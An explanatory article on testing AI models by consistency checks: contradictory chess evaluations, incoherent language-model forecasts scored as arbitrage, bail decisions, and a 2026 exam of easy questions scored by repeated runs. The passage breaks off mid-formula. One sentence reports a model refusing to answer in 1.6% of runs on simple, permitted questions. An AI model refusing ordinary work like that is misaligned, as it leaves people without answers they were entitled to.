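A tester who doesn't know the right answers can still catch a model giving answers that cannot all be right, but consistent answers may also be wrong. Such checks are most useful when no known correct answers exist, either because the questions are about events that haven't happened yet or because the model is better at the task than anyone who could grade it.

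Fluri and colleagues use the example of a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. In 2023 nobody could say whether that was a good forecast. But a team can't win the cup without getting through the group stage, so if the same model gave Argentina a 40% chance of getting through it, at least one of the numbers had to be wrong.

This result is stronger evidence of a bad forecast than a single outcome usually is. An event with a 30% chance happens three times in ten, so a forecaster who said 30% can blame bad luck if it happens. Bad luck can't explain the two Argentina forecasts, because they contradict each other however the tournament turns out.

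### Turning the chessboard

Chess programs have played better than any human for decades, so no human can reliably mark their individual judgements. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that scores each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). They took four relations from the rules of the game:

- If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation.
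- Making the move that the program itself rates best should not change it much either.
- Giving White's set-up to Black and Black's to White should leave the player to move with the same chances.
- On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the position should change nothing.

For the first three relations they used 400,000 positions from master games. Rotations and reflections need positions without pawns, which are rare in those games, so they generated 200,000 of these at random, rotated or reflected each one in seven ways, and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

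| Change to the position | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The small differences mean little, partly because the program can look one move further ahead after a move, which should improve its estimate slightly. But the large ones are mistakes. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, Leela's estimate dropped to 0%, because the move had given White a chance to checkmate.

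More search made Leela more consistent. When it examined a single position per evaluation, playing the recommended move changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of cases. This fell to 0.2% with 400 positions, the setting used in the table, and to 0.03% with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 cut failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure.

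Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures deliberately. They began with 1,000 random positions, kept the ones with the biggest disagreements, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process. Over three runs, 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions examined had differences above 0.5, compared with 0.05% for random sampling. But the deliberate search found fewer differences above 0.05 (about 9% of positions, against 15%), possibly because it looked only for disagreements after a half-turn of the board, one of the seven ways of turning it. These failure rates depend heavily on the search method.

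Programs that play about equally well can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues set up two versions of another program, Stockfish, to play about as well as Leela. One used a neural network to judge positions and examined 81,000 of them per evaluation. The other, an older version, used rules written by human experts and made up for its cruder judgement by examining 4.1 million. Swapping the two sides changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions for the neural version and in 1.4% for the older one. When the older version was limited to 81,000 positions, it became weaker than the neural version and was no longer more consistent, so its advantage in consistency probably came mostly from the extra search.

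### Forecasts and bail decisions

The same team asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about the future. The questions came in related groups: an event and its opposite, four wordings of one question, or a quantity such as the men's 100-metre record in five successive years, which can only fall. A fourth kind of group tested Bayes' rule, under which the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, must equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. These are the shares of groups with what Fluri and colleagues call strong violations:

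| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance variation explains only part of the strong violations. When GPT-3.5-turbo got the same wording four times, 6% of groups had strong violations, compared with about 30% when it got four different wordings.

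The scales differ, so the bottom row is not necessarily the worst, though it looks that way. For an event and its opposite, a strong violation meant that the two probabilities added up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100%. For Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap before comparing it with the same threshold of 0.2, so a gap of just over 0.04 was enough.

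They then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question before answering. Strong violations on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but they rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on wordings and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each rise amounts to only five groups and could easily be chance. Still, there was no sign that making the model more consistent on opposites made it more consistent on the other two tests.

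Legal decisions are also hard to mark, because competent people disagree about them. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They also made ten altered versions of each record, five making the offending less serious and five making it more serious. For 78 suspects (5%), at least one alteration moved the answer in the wrong direction, for example towards bail when the record got worse. Only 10 of these cases were switches between yes and no, and the rest involved the answer "undecided".

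The rule here is a principle of fairness, not of logic. A broken rule proves an error only if the rule is beyond dispute, so the team asked about bail instead of the risk of reoffending, which could conceivably be lower for someone with an extra past crime.

In another legal test, a version of BERT predicted whether a case involved a human-rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the predicted probability was already close to 50%. But rewording the fact with the most weight in the model flipped half of the "no violation" predictions.

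### Incoherence as a guaranteed profit

It is hard to compare forecasters' overall coherence when each relation has its own scale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts ten checks on a common scale. Seven of them are below, where F(P) is the probability the forecaster gives to P.

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
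| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q mean the same |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q |
| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) |
| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |

The lower limit in the "and" row is the least obvious. If two events each have an 80% chance, each fails to happen 20% of the time. Those failures cover at most 40% of cases, so both events must happen at least 60% of the time.

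The common scale is money. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain, and is willing to bet at those odds. It will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. Trades that guarantee a profit are called arbitrage. As Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that such bets exist exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent.

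Ten cents is not yet a good measure, because the seller could repeat the trick for ever. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, and either amount can be negative. The violation score V is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For a question x and its negation, it is

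V = −2 log( √(F(x)(1 − F(not x))) + √((1 − F(x))F(not x)) )

With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 this gives

V = −2 log( √(0.5 × 0.4) + √(0.5 × 0.6) ) = −2 log(0.4472 + 0.5477) ≈ 0.01

The trader gets this profit by moving the price of rain from 0.50 to about 0.4495 and the price of no rain from 0.60 to about 0.5505, so that the two add up to 1. If it rains, the trader loses 0.1065 on the rain price and gains 0.1166 on the no-rain price. If it stays dry, the trader gains 0.0962 on the rain price and loses 0.0861 on the no-rain price. The profit is about 0.01 in both cases.

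Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is 0.01 or more, so the rain forecaster is on the borderline. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 would pass easily, scoring about 0.0001. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is as far from 1 as the total for 0.5 and 0.6, but they score about 0.057. The first implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second gives 1%, which is a much bigger disagreement than 50% against 60%.

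### Does coherence go with good forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues wanted to know whether these scores could substitute for a real test of forecasting, whose results may take years to arrive. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, but the outcomes were known by the time of the study. GPT-4o wrote the negated and combined questions, and a further automatic check removed those with faulty logic. The forecasters answered every question separately.

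The usual measure of forecasting error is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed each check, and how violation scores correlated with Brier scores across all the forecasters. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to make larger errors.

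| Check | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
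| All ten combined | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The failure rates are now out of date. They were high even by 2024 standards, but Paleka and colleagues didn't measure how much o1-mini's answers varied from run to run, so some of the failures may be random variation.

The correlations for the conditional check are impressive, but those for negation are a reason for caution. On the news questions, forecasters that handled negation more coherently tended to forecast slightly worse.

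All of these correlations rest on very few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues list 15, several of which are the same model with and without written reasoning, and they left out any that did worse than always saying 50%. With 14 unrelated data points, a correlation of 0.5 or stronger in either direction turns up by chance about 7% of the time. Better models may also simply do better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with no forecasting in it, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the combined figures in the table. (An alternative violation score, which counts how many standard deviations a set of forecasts is from coherence, did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

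The method is attractive because it can be used before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that nobody can settle until 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks in that set when it reasoned before answering.

### Coherent and wrong

Correct probabilities are always coherent, but a forecaster can also give coherent probabilities that are wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass the negation and paraphrase checks and one based on the law of total probability. By the formulas, it would pass seven of the ten checks. It would fail the "but" check, because 0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5, and the two checks that multiply conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Those two multiplication checks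 had the strongest correlations with forecasting error overall, possibly in part because a forecaster can't pass them just by hedging.

Adding more checks would rule out the lazy forecaster but not every bad one. A forecaster could write a complete fictional history of next year and answer every question with 100% or 0% according to the story. The answers would never contradict each other, but the forecasts would be worthless. Andrews points out more generally that passing every test of this kind shows only that the answers fit *some* set of beliefs, which "could be terrible".

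Making an existing forecaster more coherent might at least make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a system that asks GPT-4o-mini a question and its negation, works out the coherent prices that the trader would set, and returns the price for the original question. It can do the same with paraphrases or other related questions.

One round doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system then answers about 55% to the original (between 50% and 60%) and about 65% to the paraphrase (between 60% and 70%), and the two still disagree. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the repair up to four times over. Doing this with all ten checks would have cost about $2,500 per question by their estimate, so they used only a few. These are the results on news questions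 after four rounds:

| Repaired with | Failures on the same check | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.202 |
| Law of total probability | 27% → 20% | 0.173 |

In all four cases, the forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the repair, but their error fell slightly in two cases and rose slightly in the other two. Repairing negation also worsened the results on other checks. Failures on the "and" check rose from 20% to 65%, and the average violation over all ten checks rose by half.

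The paraphrase version probably gained because it averages the answers to several wordings of the same question, which tends to cancel out random errors. Averaging would help even if coherence were not a goal.

Some evidence suggests that training a model to forecast accurately can also make its forecasts more coherent. Chandak and colleagues (2025), whose work Andrews cites, trained a model on how its forecasts turned out, without rewarding coherence, and its arbitrage violations fell.

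### Improving both at once

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) reduced both incoherence and error. They first ask which forecast to change when two conflict. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts conflict because the larger margin can't be more likely than the smaller one.

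The simplest repair is projection, which moves the forecasts to the nearest coherent set. Here it changes both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 40% and 30%, projection worsens a forecast that was exactly right.

Even then, the pair improves as a whole, since the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.04 to 0.025. With rules like this one, projection can never increase that sum when errors are measured against the true probabilities, but it can make the one forecast somebody needed less accurate.

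Yuan and colleagues' alternative is to look at the reasons behind each number. It works in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original one. They include its opposite, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and a chain in which each event implies the next. A typical group has about seven questions, including the original.
2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons.
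3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, probabilities and reasons in the group and produces a new probability for each question.

Yuan and colleagues trained the smaller model on earlier questions, giving roughly equal weight to penalties for forecasting error on the original questions, incoherence within the group, and straying far from GPT-5.1's forecasts. They then tested it on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test. All of these questions came out between May and July 2026, after the smaller model's release.

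The related questions seem sound. An automatic judge removed the faulty groups, and Yuan and colleagues checked 150 of the remaining groups by hand and found no errors.

GPT-5.1's original forecasts were still quite incoherent. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should sum to 1, but the average squared gap was 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. After reconciliation, the typical gap fell to about 7 points and the Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138.

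The next table compares the full method with some alternatives. Each figure is the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative is better. "Sums" covers opposites and sets of exclusive outcomes, whose probabilities must add up to 1, and "chains" covers events that imply one another.

| Method | Brier score | Violations, sums | Violations, chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
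| Without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Without the penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Plain average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Projection removed every violation but reduced the error less than a third as much as the full method did. GPT-5.1 also removed every violation when it was given the forecasts and the rules, but not the reasons, and told to reconcile them, but its forecasts became worse. This result directly shows that making forecasts perfectly coherent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

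Without the reasons, the smaller model did no better than projection on error, though it still removed about four fifths of the violations. This makes sense because a model given only "40%" and "50%" has little basis for judging which forecast is more reliable. It has more basis if the reasons show that one forecast relies on last week's polls and the other on a general impression of the party.

Yuan and colleagues argue correctly that improving both measures together requires all the ingredients, but their results also suggest that the two improvements have largely separate causes. Dropping the penalty for incoherence did not detectably worsen the Brier score, and neither did replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the same one. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from training a model to weigh written reasons. Even the plain average of ten forecasts did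 not have reliably higher error than the full method.

GPT-5.1 forecast less accurately when questions were negated, which may help explain why repairing negation backfired for ArbitrageForecaster. A forecast for "X will not happen" is also a forecast for X, so both should have the same Brier score, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites. After reconciliation, the scores were 0.138 and 0.141. If GPT-4o-mini was also less accurate on negated questions, mixing in those answers would have combined its better forecasts with worse ones.

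The method handles only three kinds of relation, none of which involves conditional probabilities. It is therefore unknown whether the reconciled forecasts would pass the conditional checks, which in 2024 were the most closely related to forecasting error.

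## Is an inconsistency a lasting contradiction or chance variation?

An inconsistency can be either a lasting contradiction or chance variation. To tell which, researchers need to run the same question repeatedly and also test several versions of it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did both in *Humanity's First Exam*, using questions that are easy for people. On average, about half of the models' shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in every run, and about half from questions it got right in some runs and wrong in others.

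### Why one run is not enough

If a tester runs only one round, asking each question once, models B and C from the Lima example can look identical. Model B contradicts itself in every round and model C in one round out of five, so conflicting answers could come from either. Answers that agree rule out model B, but if the model is C, the test has missed its fault.

Two measures help to separate these cases. The tester asks a question n times, counts the c correct answers, and computes

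pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and is zero if b is larger than a. If someone picks k of the n runs at random, pass@k is the chance that at least one of them is correct and pass^k is the chance that they all are. With k = 1 both equal c/n, the ordinary accuracy on that question.

Suppose a model gets a question right in 5 of 6 runs. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 0.83. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs. Only one run is wrong, so every pick includes a correct one, and pass@4 is 1.00. Only 5 of the 15 picks contain only correct runs, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33.

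| Correct runs out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(It may seem more natural to raise 5/6 to the fourth power, which gives 0.48. But 5/6 is only an estimate of the model's true success rate, and the fourth power of an estimate is too high on average. If the true rate really is 5/6, some sets of six runs will score 1.00, some 0.33 and some 0.07 or less, and those scores average out at 0.48.)

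Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a missing ability from an unreliable one. A model that always gets one question right and another wrong has the same 50% average accuracy as a model that gets each right half the time. Over six runs of each question, the first model averages 0.50 on both pass@4 and pass^4, while the second, with three correct runs per question, scores 1.00 on pass@4 and 0 on pass^4.

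Even six runs are too few to show whether an inconsistency on a single question is lasting or due to chance. A model with a 20% chance of answering correctly will fail all six runs about a quarter of the time, and one with a 90% chance will pass all six only about half the time. Averages over hundreds of questions are much more reliable.

### Building Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google started from widely shared social media posts in which leading models failed at simple tasks. They gathered 500 trial questions, sorted them into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects, reading charts and reversing strings of letters, and wrote new questions for each ability.

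Each new base question had to test a single ability, and at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had to get it wrong at least once in four runs. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could do it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. These filters left 321 base questions.

The team then wrote four variants of each base question, changing details such as names, clause order or picture layout while keeping the ability tested and the difficulty the same. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it, and they dropped six base questions for which they could not find four such variants.

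These variants ask different questions, so their correct answers can differ. One family uses pictures of words in coloured letters. The base question asks for the colour of the second letter of every word. The variants ask about the third letter of each word on a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of every word on a whiteboard. A model that gets one of these right and another wrong has failed to do something it just did in a nearly identical case, but it has not contradicted itself as model B does.

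Four people answered each base question with pen and paper, without calculators, web searches or word counters. They got 80.3% of the answers right and typically took a minute and a half. Kelly and colleagues kept the 251 families (out of 315) whose base question at least three of the four people had solved.

They then audited the questions and discarded 115 of those 251 families for ambiguous questions, wrong gold answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. So nearly half were faulty, even though careful writers had made them and most people had solved the base questions. Without the audit, some of those faults would have counted as model failures.

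Finally, the team removed one variant from each family, choosing one the audit had flagged or, if there was none, a redundant one that the models found easy. The finished test has 136 families of four questions, 544 in all. On the 136 base questions that remained, 90.8% of people's answers were correct. That figure is slightly inflated, because the team had used the same answers to decide which questions to keep.

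### What the family scores show

Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question, without tools. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 then checked the answers graded wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly right.

For a family, they multiply the four pass^4 scores together, which gives the chance that 16 runs, four on each question, are all correct. A model with six correct runs on three of the questions and five on the fourth scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33 = 0.33. One slip in 24 runs therefore costs two thirds of the family's score. These are the results for half of the models at their highest tested reasoning effort, in per cent:

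| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
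| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The family scores have margins of error of about 4 to 8 points, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. But the family score separates the models far more than accuracy does. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single runs and 29.4 points behind on families. Some of that gap comes from refusals rather than ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, and its family score would have been 67.4% if those refusals had counted as correct.

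The two leftmost gaps in each row are a better guide than the family score to whether errors last. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, so it got nearly every question right every time or wrong every time. The figures imply that it failed about 11 of the 544 questions in all six runs, and that those questions produced roughly nine tenths of its wrong answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's two scores are 31 points apart, and questions it never solved account for at most about half of its wrong answers.

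Kelly and colleagues found that in nearly every family at least one of 16 runs succeeds, and they conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. This standard is lenient, because a model that always solved one question in each family and always failed the other three would also score 100%.

### Testing for a missing ability

A better test is to check how failures are distributed within a family. If a model can't read the colours of letters at all, it should fail all four questions in the neon-sign family. If it can read them and only slips on particular questions, failing one should do little to predict whether it fails the other three.

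Gemini 4 Carbon's average pass^4 is 93.8%. If its failures on the four questions in a family were independent, its family score would be about

0.938⁴ ≈ 0.774

or 77.4%. At the other extreme, if failures always came in complete families, so that the model either passed all four questions or failed all four, the family score would be the same as the score for single questions, 93.8%. The observed score was 80.5%, about a fifth of the way from independence to complete clustering.

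The other leading models show the same pattern. Among the top 12, family scores were 1.9 to 7.8 points above the independence baseline. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models failed any run, it got three of the four questions right in all six runs. A missing ability can therefore explain only a small part of the failures. Even the excess over the baseline does not prove that any ability is missing, because some families are harder than others, and that alone makes failures cluster.

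Different models tend to fail the same question, so the failures are not random slips. In question families where at least three models failed, the question with the most failures accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average. If each model's failures had landed on a random question in the family, the figure would have been 43%. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question produced 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three together produced 11 in 324 runs.

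Either something about that variant is hard for models in general, or the question is faulty. Kelly and colleagues had checked this family by hand and found its answer unambiguous, which makes a faulty question less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the question is sound, the models share a weakness much narrower than "spatial reasoning". It could depend on a detail that nobody meant to test, such as one object partly hiding another, which played a part in 16% of all failed cases (counting each model-question pair once).

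A persistent error does not necessarily show that a model lacks the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, a model may fail one question every time but consistently answer three similar ones correctly.

### Vision and reasoning effort

A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to visual perception, including 31% to misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting objects. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and put the share of visual errors at 72%. No human checked the labels systematically. Visual errors were likely to be common because 58% of the questions contain an image, but scores also differ by subject. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 97.5% on mathematics and symbols and 69.9% on vision.

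People showed the opposite pattern. On the original 315 base questions, they were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and symbols (76%). They did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. So the questions that are easy for people are a poor guide to those that are easy for models, at least in a collection like this one.

Many of the visual errors were small. In 40% of all failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In another 8%, the model solved the familiar version of an altered riddle or accepted a false premise.

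Kelly and colleagues also ran the models at lower reasoning effort. The last three columns below are family pass^4 scores, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and effort | pass@4 | pass^4 | All families | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 97.9 | 90.7 | 74.3 | 57.2 | 83.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 95.6 | 84.4 | 63.1 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
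| Gemini 4 Carbon, highest | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 86.4 | 71.4 | 35.3 | 43.9 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, highest | 94.5 | 89.2 | 67.6 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, low | 97.6 | 96.0 | 86.8 | 95.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, highest | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. At low effort, it solved almost every question at least some of the time. With more effort, its pass@4 stayed the same but its pass^4 rose by nearly 7 points. The extra reasoning removed most of the chance errors and left the lasting ones, though it averaged only 204 tokens per answer, up from 14.

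Higher reasoning effort helps much more with symbols than with pictures. Across all 18 models, it raised family scores by an average of 28.5 points on tasks with strict constraints (for example, rules about the format of the answer) and by 1.9 points on counting objects. A model that reasons for longer can catch a mistake in a step it has written down, but if it has misread the picture, it may base the rest of its reasoning on the wrong count.

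Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing from higher effort, although it wrote more than twelve times as much. It was already reliable at low effort, where it wrote 787 tokens per answer, so "low effort" doesn't mean the same thing for every model.

### How much of the error is chance?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses one number to measure how much of a model's error comes from chance variation. It splits the error on a question into bias (the mistake in the model's average behaviour) and variance (how much its answers differ from run to run), then divides the variance by the total error. The paper calls this share "error-incoherence", a term that does not refer to breaking the rules of probability. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means all of its errors are inconsistent.

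*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that the calculation counts nearly all of the error on a question as variance whenever the model's most common answer is correct. A model that gets a question right 999 times in 1,000 therefore scores about 1 on it, the same as a model that gets it right 5 times in 6.

The incoherence score measures the share of a model's errors that come from chance variation, not how often those errors happen. I think the problem is more with how people might read the score than with the score itself. *The Hot Mess of AI* acknowledges that a model with fewer errors can have a higher score. A model that unlearns its lasting mistakes will look more "incoherent" even if it makes chance errors no more often than before. The share is useful only alongside the error rate, which is an argument for reporting pass@4 and pass^4 separately.

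### What the exam cannot measure

The team included each question because some model had failed it or a very similar one, and threw out questions that every model on their panel could answer. The scores therefore do not estimate how often models fail at simple tasks, and a family score of 80.5% does not mean that Gemini 4 Carbon is unreliable on a fifth of easy tasks. Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after the questions were finished, which makes the selection less unfair to them, but they probably share many weaknesses with the models the team used to select the questions.

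The comparison with people is also uneven. People answered each base question once and never saw the variants, while a model had to be right 16 times out of 16. If a person made random errors on 9.2% of questions, the error rate in the exam's human baseline, they would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. Real people's errors aren't random, and someone who gets the same question four times will remember it, so nobody knows what the human family score would be. On single tries, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% over the whole exam, compared with 90.8% for people on the base questions.

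### Rewording against rerunning

The variants in Humanity's First Exam are different tasks, so the exam can't show how much a change of wording alone matters. Calderon and colleagues found that neither of their two phrasings was harder overall, but individual answers could still have changed. Among older models, many did change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 on questions about common misconceptions, each worded several ways. The model's accuracy was 52.3% on the original wording and 52.7% when scored by the most common result across all the wordings. These two results differed for 16.5% of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

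Some of those changes could have happened without any rewording. To find out how many, the same team ran a controlled comparison, reported in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Four models answered about 400 questions on facts, misconceptions and school arithmetic. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7.

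On the misconceptions, two answers from the model Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Wording mattered more than chance in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and subject. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on obscure facts, where it got only about 1% of the questions right, so its correctness had little room to vary.

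This affects how testers should use their runs. When the team spread five attempts over five wordings instead of repeating one wording five times, the chance of at least one success rose by 1.1 to 9.7 points, and the chance of five successes fell by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Someone who measures pass^5 by repeating a single wording will therefore think a model more reliable than its users will find it. (Human checkers agreed with the team's automatic check of the paraphrases about 97% of the time, so a few faulty paraphrases may have added to the effect, but probably not much.)

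The right measure depends on how the model is used. One correct answer across five wordings of a question is enough if a program can test each answer and ask again after a failure, but all five have to be right if nobody checks. Faghih and colleagues found that in about half of the pairs of models with nearly the same average score, the order of the two models depended on which standard was applied. On a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 8B scored 10.0 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B when all five wordings had to be answered correctly, but 9.3 points lower when at least one did.

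These models are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the newest ones.

### Incoherence that survives rewording

Stated probabilities raise the same problem. A forecaster that gives 50% for rain and 60% for no rain is incoherent, but it might have said 40% for rain if asked again. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tries to separate incoherence that disappears when the question is reworded from incoherence that remains.

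The test uses the law of total probability. If exactly one of several possibilities z must be true, then

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

In one of Potash's items, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and each source has a record of past reports. X is the plant closing, and z is whether one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful or careless. The records imply a 25.8% chance that the Gazette is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if it is and a 37.4% chance if it isn't, so

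P(X) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

A model gets each of these questions in a separate conversation, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. Potash then combines the model's answers about the parts in the same way and compares the result, D, with its direct answer about the plant. Where Paleka and colleagues measured incoherence as a guaranteed profit, Potash uses the difference in log-odds, which he calls the residual:

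r = log( P(X) / (1 − P(X)) ) − log( D / (1 − D) )

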